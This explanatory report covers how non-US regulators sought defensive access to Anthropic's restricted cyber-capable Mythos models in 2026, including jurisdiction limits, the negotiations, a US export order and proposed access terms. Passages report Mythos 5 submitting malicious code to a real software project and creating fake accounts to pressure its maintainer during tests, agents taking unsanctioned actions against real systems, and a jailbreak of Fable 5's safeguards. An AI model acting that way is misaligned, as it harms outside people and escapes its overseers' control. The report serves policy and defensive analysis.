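# What foreign regulators can do about dangerous AI capabilities held abroad

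## Why can a regulator not simply regulate a model built abroad?

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build most of them, but the models can cause harm in many other countries. A developer's home government, meaning the government of the country where it is based, can license the company, tax it, search its offices and restrict its exports. A foreign regulator, meaning a public authority in any other country, has none of these powers at the developer's headquarters. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) describes such countries as having to govern models from companies they "cannot license or tax".

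A dangerous capability is a model's ability to give serious help with large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems or making biological weapons. It develops in training and is passed on to products that other firms build on the model. Foreign authorities have so far acted mainly on cyber capability, most clearly in the case of a model called Claude Mythos Preview.

### What Claude Mythos Preview can do

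Anthropic, an American AI developer, announced the model on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan a general release. Under Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the bank JPMorganChase, would use the model to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems. All eleven have their headquarters in the United States. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access.

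Finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits are different skills. A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is a working method of using it to break in. Many vulnerabilities never lead to an exploit. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used video library, that Anthropic's researchers thought would be hard to turn into an attack.

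*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reported large gains in finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. In a repeat of the experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181. It found flaws in every major operating system and browser, including a 27-year-old bug that let an outsider crash machines running OpenBSD, a system known for its security. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs and cost less than $20,000. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for a way to take control of a remote machine and had a complete exploit the next morning. This is perhaps the most worrying result for a regulator, because a shortage of skilled people has long limited the number of serious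 attackers.

The British government's AI Security Institute also tested the model, using hacking puzzles and a simulated company network (*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*). Mythos Preview solved 73% of the expert-level puzzles; before April 2025, every model had failed at that level. The network attack had 32 steps and would take a human about 20 hours. The model finished it in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. But the simulation had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The Institute therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks once it has a way in.

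Some critics thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence by the research organisation Epoch AI, supports the company's claims about developing exploits but casts more doubt on its claims about discovering vulnerabilities. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks, most of which measure exploit development, and placed Mythos about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the same trend.

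There was no comparable test of the model's ability to find flaws, so Epoch AI looked at public records from 21 organisations. The number of serious vulnerabilities exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and by 262% in May. But Project Glasswing came with up to $100 million of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws on the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl, one of the most heavily audited pieces of software in the world, and raised four false alarms, according to curl's maintainers. A start-up called AISLE reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. Epoch AI still credited the model with fewer false alarms and better judgement of severity, which save defenders a lot of work.

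Keeping Mythos Preview off the market withholds less than it first appears to, because attackers can already look for flaws with older or freely available models. They still lack the model's faster way of turning a flaw into a break-in, but Epoch AI's trend line suggests that they will lack it for months rather than years, and few legislatures can act that quickly.

### Why the harm reaches countries where nobody sells the model

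The same operating systems, browsers and network software run almost everywhere. An attacker who has an exploit developed with a foreign model can use that exploit over the internet against a hospital in a country where the government has never heard of the model and citizens cannot buy it. Banning local sale of the model would keep it from local defenders without stopping the attacker.

Fixing software carries its own risk. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026) describes how a published fix gives attackers a guide to the flaw, which they use against the many machines whose owners have not yet installed it. Carlini and colleagues found that Mythos Preview can write exploits for these published flaws as well as for unknown ones. In its May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than ten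 thousand serious vulnerabilities, and that checking, disclosing and patching them had become the slow part. Each fix should eventually make software safer, but in the meantime it exposes whoever is slow to update. A country outside the project has neither the model nor advance notice of which fixes will be urgent.

### The power to make a rule and the power to enforce it

International lawyers divide a state's authority over people and companies into three kinds. *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction* (Ryngaert, 2021) gives the definitions from the American Law Institute's 2018 restatement of US foreign relations law. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make law for persons, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority to apply law to them, usually through courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is the authority to compel compliance. Different rules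 govern each kind, and a state can have jurisdiction to prescribe without jurisdiction to enforce.

A state's power to prescribe, or make law, extends well beyond its borders. A state can make law for its own territory and for its nationals abroad. Under the effects doctrine, it can also make law for foreign conduct that does harm at home. The restatement text reproduced in H2O's *Territorial Principle* extends a state's authority to conduct that has "a substantial effect within its territory".

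Competition authorities have relied on this idea for decades. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Intel Corporation Inc v European Commission* (2017), the American chipmaker Intel argued that the Commission had no authority over its agreements with Lenovo, a Chinese computer maker, on processors for delivery in China. The Court rejected the argument. EU competition law applies, it held, when a company's conduct will foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in the Union. Probable effects are enough, and the Court looked at Intel's conduct as a whole: the Lenovo agreements belonged to a strategy of keeping a rival's chips out of Lenovo notebooks everywhere, Europe included. (Intel lost on jurisdiction, but the Court sent the case back to the lower court on another ground.)

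A case about a dangerous AI model would be harder to win on this basis. Intel's strategy was aimed at the market where the harm appeared, whereas a developer that trains a model with hacking skills usually harms nobody abroad until someone else misuses it. A court would have to decide whether an effect that depends on a third party's crime is "immediate". Foreseeability looks easier to show, at least where the developer has published evidence of what its model can do. Ryngaert notes that the restatement also requires a "genuine connection" between the state and what it regulates, and argues that general principles such as non-intervention and proportionality should restrain states that claim too much jurisdiction. Still, a parliament that wants its AI law to cover foreign developers can usually find a connection to base it on, most easily the sale of the model in its territory.

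A state may not enforce its laws on another state's territory without that state's consent, or a treaty or custom that permits it. An official with a European or Kenyan inspection order would therefore have no right to search a laboratory in California. In the Intel case, the Commission fined the company €1.06 billion, but the Intel premises that the Court named in its account of the 2005 inspections were in Germany, Spain, Italy and the United Kingdom, all EU members at the time.

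A regulator may also be unable to compel a foreign company to hand over documents held abroad. In the UK Supreme Court's *R (KBR, Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), British fraud investigators had given an executive of an American company a notice in London, demanding papers that the company held in the United States. The company had a British subsidiary but had never itself done business in Britain. The court held unanimously that the investigators could not compel the company to produce the papers. It found that Parliament had meant them to seek evidence abroad through mutual legal assistance, under which one state asks another to collect it. The ruling depended on the wording of one statute, and Parliament could write a broader one. That would give the demand a stronger legal basis, but Britain could still punish a company for ignoring it only through whatever the company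 had within British reach.

Some newer laws allow inspections abroad but give regulators little power to act alone. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), known as DORA, lets EU financial authorities oversee the technology companies that banks depend on. According to Out-Law News, the authorities can inspect such a company's site in Britain only if the company consents and the British regulators have been notified and do not object.

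A regulator can also struggle to collect a fine from a company abroad. Britain's online safety law covers foreign services with British users, and the regulator Ofcom can fine them up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. Yet Ofcom's *What happens when a company doesn’t pay a fine* (2026) says that if a company has no British assets, recovery can depend on whether a foreign court will recognise a British judgment. Figueiredo (2026), in *US forum 4chan mocks UK watchdog as a giant hamster*, reported that the American forum refused to comply after a £520,000 fine and questioned whether Ofcom's orders had any force in the United States. Ofcom can ask a court to have a persistently non-compliant site blocked in Britain, but it cannot shut the site down worldwide. Blocking makes sense for a website, since the harm to British users comes through the site, but it would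 give very little protection against a hacking model, because attackers could use the model from another country.

### Five situations

A foreign regulator's position therefore depends heavily on who can use the model and where the developer is. Five situations need different answers.

- The developer sells the model locally. The regulator has a territorial connection and can attach conditions to the sale, with loss of the market as the final sanction. This is the strongest position a foreign regulator can have.
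- The developer offers the model only to selected partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A regulator may have authority over a partner in its own country, for instance a bank, and through it some view of the model. If the developer has chosen no partner there, even that is missing. Selective access can last: in October 2026 Anthropic was offering a successor, Claude Mythos 5.1, through three tiers of access for security professionals who qualify.
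- The developer uses the model only in-house. Anthropic's researchers worked with Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement, and a foreign regulator might not learn that such a model exists. In-house use can still touch outsiders. Schwab and colleagues cite disclosures from July 2026 in which two developers and the AI Security Institute described AI agents taking unsanctioned action against real systems and people during tests; the Institute counted nineteen such events in ten evaluation runs.
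- The developer releases open weights, the trained parameters that anyone can download and run. Copies spread beyond the developer's control, so an order to withdraw the model comes too late even if the developer obeys. The regulator can still reach people and companies in its own territory who host or use the copies.
- The developer is in an unfriendly state, whose government will not pass on warnings or help to collect evidence. This can be true of a model in any of the other situations, and it closes the route that the UK Supreme Court pointed to in the KBR case.

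A model can move between these situations quickly. Mythos Preview went from in-house use to selected partners within weeks, and a regulator whose powers apply only once a model is sold locally would have had no authority over it at either stage.

### Which authorities are involved

Several kinds of public body deal with dangerous capabilities, and their powers vary from country to country. The table gives the usual division.

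| Authority | Whom it can compel | What it has to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| AI regulator | Companies that offer models on its market, as far as its statute goes | Entry to a laboratory abroad; facts about models that nobody offers locally |
| Cyber agency | In some countries, operators of essential services; in others it can only warn and advise | Early notice of flaws from foreign developers and software makers |
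| Financial supervisor | Banks, insurers and other firms that it licenses, and sometimes their technology suppliers | Inspection of a supplier's sites abroad |
| Evaluation institute | Usually nobody | The model itself, for testing |
| Foreign ministry | Nobody abroad | Help from the home government; treaty commitments |

Technical knowledge and legal power often belong to different bodies. The AI Security Institute could measure what Mythos Preview does to a simulated network, but its published response was advice to install updates, control access and keep logs. Schwab and colleagues found that almost every evaluation body in their survey lacks the power to act on its results. Financial supervisors, by contrast, have firm authority over banks but typically much less expertise in frontier models. They have also found ways to reach foreign companies. According to the European Parliament's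 summary, DORA requires critical technology suppliers from outside the EU to set up a subsidiary inside it.

A foreign ministry's main asset is its access to the developer's home government, which has power over the developer. Governments can also ask each other for mutual legal assistance, but states created it to gather evidence for criminal cases, so it is poorly suited to a request to test a model that has not yet harmed anyone. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it was already discussing the model's offensive and defensive abilities with US officials. Foreign authorities that wanted access had to negotiate for it.

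## What happened when foreign authorities asked for access to Claude Mythos?

The negotiations ran from April to September 2026, and some countries waited much longer than others. Britain's AI Security Institute was an early tester of Mythos Preview. Canada and Japan announced on 2 June that they had access. The European Union began asking for access in April, but in early September its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had only just started testing a Mythos model.

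### April and May: the first requests

The AI Security Institute had a head start because it had been measuring the cyber skills of AI models since 2023. Its tests did not give British companies access to the model. In mid-May, Reuters' *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks* (2026) still described British and European banks as ones to which Anthropic hoped to extend access.

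Other governments approached Anthropic in April. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, discussed the model with company executives and told The Logic afterwards that he was confident in his government's safety measures. India negotiated with the US government and with Anthropic at its American headquarters, according to Free Press Journal's *India In Talks With US, Anthropic To Get Mythos' Early Access*. The European Commission also pressed for access, and Anthropic said it was limiting access because of the risk of misuse.

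By late April, Anthropic planned to add about 70 organisations to the 50 or so that already had Mythos, but the White House objected. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* gives two reasons for the objection. Officials feared misuse, and they doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the work of government users, which included the National Security Agency. The fear of misuse had some basis, since a small group from a private online forum had gained access to Mythos on the day Anthropic announced the restricted release. It is unclear whether the 70 included any foreign authority. The objection does not seem to have been a formal legal order, but Anthropic did not announce an expansion until June.

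On 6 May, the European Parliament's internal market committee held a hearing on the cyber risks of such models. Anthropic declined to attend, saying the invitation had come at short notice. Lucilla Sioli, the head of the Commission's AI Office, confirmed that talks with the company had not yet produced access, LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, was less worried about the delay. He said companies were already using less sophisticated models to repair their flaws, and he expected a painful few years but no "doomsday".

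Thirty other members of Parliament, from six political groups, wrote to the Commission that month to demand access for ENISA. On 11 May the Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic (Schaefer, 2026, *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*). At the same briefing he welcomed OpenAI's offer of a rival model.

Japan made faster progress by going through the US Treasury. On 12 May, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Japanese finance minister, Katayama Satsuki, that her government and Japanese companies would have access to Anthropic's model within two weeks, according to Jiji Press' *Japan Seen Obtaining Access to Mythos AI Model Soon*.

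Financial authorities also asked what the model had found. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, chairs the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial rules among the G20 economies. In a speech on 15 April, he had named Mythos as one of two events that had pushed cyber risk up regulators' rankings. On 18 May, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Anthropic would brief the FSB's members, at Bailey's request, on weaknesses the model had identified in the global financial system. The FSB's spokesperson said only that the board welcomed engagement with Anthropic "and other firms".

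A central bank can learn from such a briefing where to look, but the briefing does not let it examine its own systems with the model. It is hard to tell from public statements whether the briefing took place. In late August, the Financial Stability Board (2026) published a letter in which Bailey warned G20 ministers about frontier AI and cyber risk and called for steps to support safe model releases. The announcement of the letter does not mention a briefing by Anthropic.

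Commission officials travelled to San Francisco and met Anthropic on 29 May. Over the following weekend, the company told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026).

### June: a wider release, then an export order

Anthropic announced on 2 June that about 150 more organisations, in more than 15 countries, would join the project. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the company had spent several weeks working on the expansion with its partners, the security industry and the US government, and each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. A list of the countries, obtained by the Financial Times and reproduced in Capital Brief's *Anthropic expands Mythos to 200 organisations*, included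 Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain, India, Japan, South Korea and seven EU member states. So in June, organisations in France, Germany and other EU countries were set to get access while the EU's own agency was still negotiating.

Canada's government received access through the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, part of the country's signals intelligence agency. In Japan, the government and some financial institutions received access. In the Financial Services Agency's *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026), Katayama said that Japan and the US Treasury had been in agreement on the participants "for some time" and had coordinated the timing of the announcement. The banks would make their own contracts with Anthropic, and the Japanese government would pay nothing. She understood that access had been granted but did not know when testing would begin. Asia News Network's *Japan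 given access to Anthropic’s Mythos to boost cyber defence* (2026) reports that Japan counts 15 industries as critical infrastructure and that the government did not disclose whether any company outside finance had received access.

The Financial Times also named ENISA as a recipient before the agency had access. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reported that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable safeguards, and that an ENISA official said the agency had no active access. According to Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, a source said the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access.

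They had not agreed when the US government stepped in. Anthropic had just launched Mythos 5 for selected users and Fable 5, the same model with tighter restrictions, for the general public. On 12 June, the company received an export-control directive from the Commerce Department. An export control restricts the supply of a technology to foreign countries or foreign nationals. This one suspended access to both models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, because it saw no other way to be sure of complying.

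The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of getting around Fable 5's safeguards. According to Anthropic, the method amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, which other public models could do without a jailbreak. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House that led to the letter. Amazon was one of the companies with early access to Mythos Preview.

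The directive did not name Mythos Preview, and Anthropic said that its other models were unaffected. *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order* (Constantin, 2026) reports that two American firms, the network company Cisco and the industrial-security company Dragos, confirmed that they still had the Preview. ENISA did not have working access when the directive was issued, so the directive seems to have blocked an offer still under negotiation, although the article describes ENISA as cut off. It is less clear whether foreign organisations that already had the Preview kept it, because both firms that confirmed their access are American and Constantin concluded that the pattern of access followed the export rule.

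Allied governments drew a broader lesson about the risk of depending on American suppliers. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* points to a presidential memorandum, issued a week before the directive, under which no company may be able to cut the US military off from an AI system it depends on. Washington then made Anthropic cut off US allies. On 14 June the Commission protested that export controls "should not be discriminatory" (Euronews, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*, 2026). India sought a promise of no more abrupt cutoffs and, according to OECD's *US Assures India of Continued Access to Advanced AI Technologies* (2026), received an assurance from Washington.

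The government relaxed the order in stages. By 27 June it had allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to certain American organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the restrictions. Fable 5 became generally available again, but Mythos 5 was at first restored only to approved organisations in the United States.

### July to September: ENISA gets a model

On 7 July the European Commission published an action plan on AI and cybersecurity, in which it promised a European blueprint for access to advanced models, a secure platform for testing them and an evaluation capacity that would start work in 2027 (European Commission, *Commission presents EU Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On 2 August the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act, the EU's main AI law, against developers of general-purpose models.

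Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it. This was 156 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and about a hundred days after it made its offer. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA is allowed to use the model only for defence and did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1. The AI Security Institute had not received Mythos 5.1 either, according to an insider. Neither Anthropic nor the Commission said which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA was testing. The configuration matters because a version with strict safeguards may refuse the tasks a tester wants to measure.

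The kinds of access in this table allow very different things. Each entry's date is when it was publicly confirmed or reported.

| Recipient | What it received | When | How it came about |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Mythos Preview, for testing | April | Anthropic gave access to an established tester |
| Canadian Centre for Cyber Security | Membership of Project Glasswing | 2 June | Talks with Anthropic from April; expansion prepared with the US government |
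| Japanese government and some banks | Access to Mythos Preview, with work still to start | 2 June | Agreement with the US Treasury; contracts between the banks and Anthropic |
| Organisations in India and Australia | Places in Project Glasswing, according to the Financial Times | 2 June | India negotiated with Washington and Anthropic |
| Financial Stability Board | Plan for a briefing | Reported 18 May | Request by its chair |
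| ENISA | An offer in May, then Mythos 5 for defensive testing | 10 September | Commission talks with Anthropic, interrupted by the export order |

### Why did the EU wait so long?

Much of the delay came from the need for approval in Washington, which affected every country that wanted to use the model. The White House opposed a wider release in April, in May the Treasury gave Japan a date for access, and Anthropic prepared the June expansion with the government's involvement. Ten days after that expansion, the Commerce Department showed that it could withdraw a model worldwide in an afternoon. Katayama seems to have understood this arrangement, since she said that Anthropic was formally a private company but also spoke of the government as "taking a leading role".

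Still, American approval cannot explain why the EU got access later than the countries that obtained it in June. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA within days of admitting Canada and Japan, and none of the reports mentions a specific American objection to ENISA. The export order was in force for 18 of the roughly hundred days between the offer and the start of testing. Mythos 5 remained limited to American organisations for some time after the order ended, and it is unclear when foreign ones became eligible or whether Anthropic or the government set the condition. But the order does little to explain the delay before 12 June, and it did not name the Preview, the model ENISA had originally expected.

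The better explanation for those months is that the two sides could not agree on terms. Nieuws.nl's *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI* (2026) reports intense negotiation over how far ENISA could use the model, and Techzine, drawing on Bloomberg, describes months of dispute about the nature and scope of access. Security was an issue from the start, because Anthropic required safeguards from every new partner and the EU had no suitable mechanism in place when the offer came. The EU's secure testing platform was not due until the end of 2026. Anthropic declined to comment, and nobody outside the talks can tell whether it demanded more of ENISA than of Canada's cyber agency, or whether ENISA asked for more than the others did.

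A record of earlier testing helped the British most. Harry Law, a researcher at Cambridge, told Schaefer that the EU's AI Office was "an unknown quantity while the UK AISI has a proven track record". Anthropic kept using the British institute, which helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model launched in June. A developer that wants skilled testers and few leaks has good reason to return to a body it knows. But a testing record explains access for testing better than access for defence. Katayama credited her talks with Bessent for Japan's place in the project and mentioned no history of testing Anthropic's models. Even with its good record, the British institute did not get the latest version in September.

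Some European politicians attributed the EU's delay in getting access to weak legal leverage, and part of the chronology fits that explanation. Regnier said in May that the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5 less than six weeks after they began. However, The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* notes that the Commission has not said whether pressure produced the agreement. Anthropic made its offer two months before the powers took effect, and Canada and Japan negotiated access without any public threat of legal action. A lack of legal power therefore does not explain why the EU got access after them. It may explain why the Commission could do so little about the delay, though whether the AI Act would have covered a model that Anthropic did not sell in Europe is a separate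 question.

The evidence supports two main causes: American control over the timing for everyone, and a slow negotiation over terms that was specific to the EU. The second is less certain because it rests mostly on unnamed sources and the terms are not public.

### What OpenAI's offer changed

On 11 May, OpenAI offered the Commission's AI Office, European governments and businesses an alternative to Mythos, a cyber version of its GPT-5.5 model, together with security briefings from its engineers. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the effort for the company, wrote to the Commission and said OpenAI had begun contacting member states. He argued that AI companies "shouldn't be the sole arbiters of cyber safety". OpenAI had an obvious commercial interest in making that argument while a competitor was refusing access.

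The offer gave European defenders a way to start work without Anthropic. GPT-5.5 was a serious substitute. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that the AI Security Institute found that both GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview had far outpaced its estimate of how fast cyber capabilities were growing. Japan also started with GPT-5.5. Katayama said on 2 June that work with it was already under way there, while work with Mythos had yet to begin. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA later received two more OpenAI models, GPT-5.6-Cyber and GPT-6 Astra. ENISA had Astra within about a week of the model's release on 3 September.

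It is harder to show that OpenAI's offer led Anthropic to make its own. Anthropic made its offer to ENISA less than three weeks later, after it had become the only one of the two still keeping the EU waiting, which must have been embarrassing. But Anthropic had wanted to expand the project since April, and by 12 May Washington was already promising access to Japan. These developments could have led to the same offer at about the same time even without OpenAI's.

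ENISA received Astra quickly, which weakens the claim that a European agency could not handle such a model safely, unless Astra came with tighter safeguards or narrower terms. The Commission can use the comparison in its next negotiation. It would not help much against another export order, because OpenAI is also an American company and the US government could apply the same controls to its models.

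## What should a request for defensive access ask for, and what does each kind allow?

Defensive access means using a restricted model, or its findings, to find and fix one's own weaknesses. In the Mythos negotiations, "access" could mean anything from a briefing for central bankers to direct use of the model. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence think tank RUSI, describes the same confusion across the industry. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate access" for outside evaluators but does not define it, and some security researchers are unsure what kind of access they have. An authority that asks only for "Mythos" would still have to negotiate what kind of access it gets.

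The table lists six kinds of access from weakest to strongest, measured by how much of the model's ability the developer hands over. Stronger access is not always more useful for repairs.

| Kind of access | What the authority learns | What it can repair | What could leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | Which kinds of system the model attacks well | Nothing specific, though it can bring forward planned updates | Hints about unfixed flaws |
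| Developer's test results | How well the model attacks, and under what conditions | Defences of a type that failed in the tests | Attack methods; details of the developer's safeguards |
| Vulnerabilities in named products | Which products have flaws | Those products, once a fix exists | A list of unfixed flaws |
| Supervised queries | Whether code that it submits has flaws | Its own code | The submitted code and the answers |
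| Use by vetted defenders | How weaknesses in its own network combine | Its code, settings and network, with repeated tests | Login details, exploits, a record of its weak points |
| Testing with safeguards removed | What an attacker could do if the safeguards failed | Weaknesses that the test exposes | An unrestrained model and complete attack plans |

### One payment system, six kinds of access

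A central bank that runs the system commercial banks use to settle large payments might want to know whether an attacker with a model like Mythos could break into it. The system contains software the central bank bought, programs its staff wrote, and thousands of settings that control who can connect to what.

A briefing, like the one Anthropic reportedly planned for the Financial Stability Board, could only help the bank set priorities. If the bank learned that the model is good at finding old flaws in network software, it might install overdue updates this weekend instead of next quarter. Briefings are quick, and one can serve many countries.

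The developer's test results would let the bank compare its network with the ones the model had broken into. The bank should also ask for the test conditions, because a break-in on an unguarded network is weak evidence that the model could break into a bank whose staff watch for alarms all night. Developers tend to publish only part of this material. Anthropic removed some passages from its public risk report on Mythos Preview and said it would show them to some external reviewers, who would also comment on whether the cuts were appropriate. A foreign authority could ask to be one of those reviewers. But that report covers the risk that the model itself might tamper with the systems of an organisation using it, so the bank would also need results on attacks by outsiders.

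A list of vulnerabilities may be all the bank needs for the software it bought. The bank would send a list of its products and versions, and the developer, or a national cyber agency as go-between, would return the known flaws in them. The bank could then install the fixes, or disconnect any product that had none. It should not ask for every candidate vulnerability. eWeek's *EU AI Cybersecurity Plan Brings Model Evaluation Into Enterprise Risk Planning* puts the number from Mythos at 23,019, and each is only a suspected flaw until somebody checks it.

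The bank's list of products would help an attacker plan, and with a list of unfixed flaws an attacker would hardly need an AI model. A developer may therefore refuse to share details before a fix exists. The bank could then ask for a warning without those details, such as advice to take a certain product offline for a few days. Such warnings may become more important. CISO Community's *Cybersecurity in the frontier AI era*, which summarises a paper by ENISA, reports that the people ENISA consulted thought attackers were likely to have exploits before fixes came out.

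Findings about products the bank has bought don't show whether its own programs are safe, because nobody outside the bank has searched those programs. They also leave out weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination, and a real break-in often combines several. Somebody has to run the model on the bank's own code and network to find these weaknesses.

Under supervised queries, the bank would submit its code, and the developer's staff or a cyber agency with its own access would run the model and return the answers. The developer keeps control of the model and can refuse a request that looks like preparation for an attack. But the bank has to show its settlement code to outsiders, possibly to a company that must obey a foreign government. The EU had a similar worry. heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos* relays a Financial Times report that ENISA's talks covered how much access Anthropic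 would have to EU systems when European bodies used the model. The bank could submit its programs in small pieces, but the model would then miss flaws in how the programs work together.

The most useful kind of access for repairs would let the bank's own engineers use the model. They could have it attack a copy of the payment system, fix the weakness it finds and run the attack again. Euronews (2026) reports that, according to American security agencies, Mythos found exploitable vulnerabilities in highly sensitive US government systems within a few hours. The bank should check which safeguards are switched on, or it might mistake a refusal to attack for proof that its system is secure.

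Testing with safeguards removed shows what an attacker could do with a stolen model, or with one whose safeguards no longer worked. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports such a test. Zero Energy is a simulated network with stronger security controls than the one Mythos Preview attacked in April, and its builders did not deliberately plant a way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both OpenAI models broke in on every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, never did.

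Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. No security team was watching, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The central bank should stop counting on attackers to lack skill or money, though it could not conclude from this test that its own system would be breached. It would rarely need to hold an unrestrained model itself, because it could give a copy of its system to an evaluation institute that already handles such models and ask for the test results.

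The bank should therefore ask immediately to be told about flaws in the products it has bought, since this requires little trust on either side. At the same time, it should negotiate to use the model on its own code and network.

### What the terms have to settle

The agreement should specify **who may use the model**, by name or role, and whether that includes contractors. It should also cover nationality, since the American export order of June 2026 applied to every foreign national, and specify who may see the results. While ENISA's terms were still unsettled, The Next Web guessed that limits on sharing findings with EU member states were one of the points of disagreement. RUSI notes that developers are reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access because it is a regulator. An authority can ease that worry by having its cyber agency use the model and promising not to penalise the developer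 on the basis of defensive findings. If it needs evidence for enforcement, it should use its legal powers to get it.

Defensive work on a payment system should use an isolated copy, because the live system connects to commercial banks that never agreed to a test. Isolation can fail even when experts run the tests. The AI Security Institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that during the institute's own tests in July, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The institute found no real-world harm. An agreement should specify who checks the isolation, who watches the model, who can stop it and who warns outsiders if it escapes.

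A request for defensive access should say who owns the findings. The authority will want to keep weaknesses in its own systems secret, but the developer needs some record of use to detect misuse, and the maker of a flawed product needs the details to fix it. A reasonable division would let the authority keep findings about its own code and have the developer delete submitted material, apart from security logs, after a set period. The authority should report flaws in other people's products to the makers. A developer has good reason to want that promise in writing, because some cyber agencies belong to intelligence services, which may be tempted to keep a flaw secret and use it for spying.

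The usual way to report a flaw to a product's maker is coordinated disclosure, which means telling the maker privately so that it can fix the flaw before anyone publishes it. The parties should agree on who contacts the maker, how long the maker has to fix the flaw, and whether the authority may warn hospitals or banks before a fix is ready. Several holders of the same model may find the same flaw, so one office should check the reports and merge duplicates. Otherwise, small volunteer projects will have to sort the reports themselves.

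**How long access lasts.** Fixed-term access is of little use if it covers only one version. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 after Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1. A request should ask for access to successor models and for notice of new ones before release.

A contract with a developer cannot stop the developer's home government from withdrawing consent. The June export order came before ENISA and Anthropic had held a meeting they arranged weeks earlier, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency to meet Anthropic under a US export cloud*. A contract can still limit the damage by giving the authority the right to keep its findings and finish reporting flaws it has already found. The authority should also store its records outside the developer's servers. It needs a substitute model, even a weaker one, preferably one that the same government cannot switch off.

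### The European blueprint

The access blueprint that the EU promised in July would write down many of these terms in advance. In its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the European Commission accepted that safety may justify restricted releases, but complained that developers often do not explain who gets access or how they decide.

The blueprint, which the Commission is preparing with ENISA, will be a guidance document for developers of models with advanced cyber capabilities. The Commission wants it to contain:

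- criteria for different kinds of applicant, including EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers;
- security conditions, and a mechanism for getting access to eligible organisations faster;
- early information from developers about planned access programmes, and exchange of knowledge among the organisations that have access;
- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws access.

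The Commission will also explore buying access jointly with member states, which might help smaller countries that developers would otherwise overlook.

The blueprint will create no new duties for developers. The Record calls the blueprint the plan's most significant measure but points out that the plan has no legal force. Its main benefit would probably be speed. Anthropic and the EU spent months on terms for a single agency, and a ready-made set of security conditions could shorten the next negotiation. Developers and Washington can both still refuse access.

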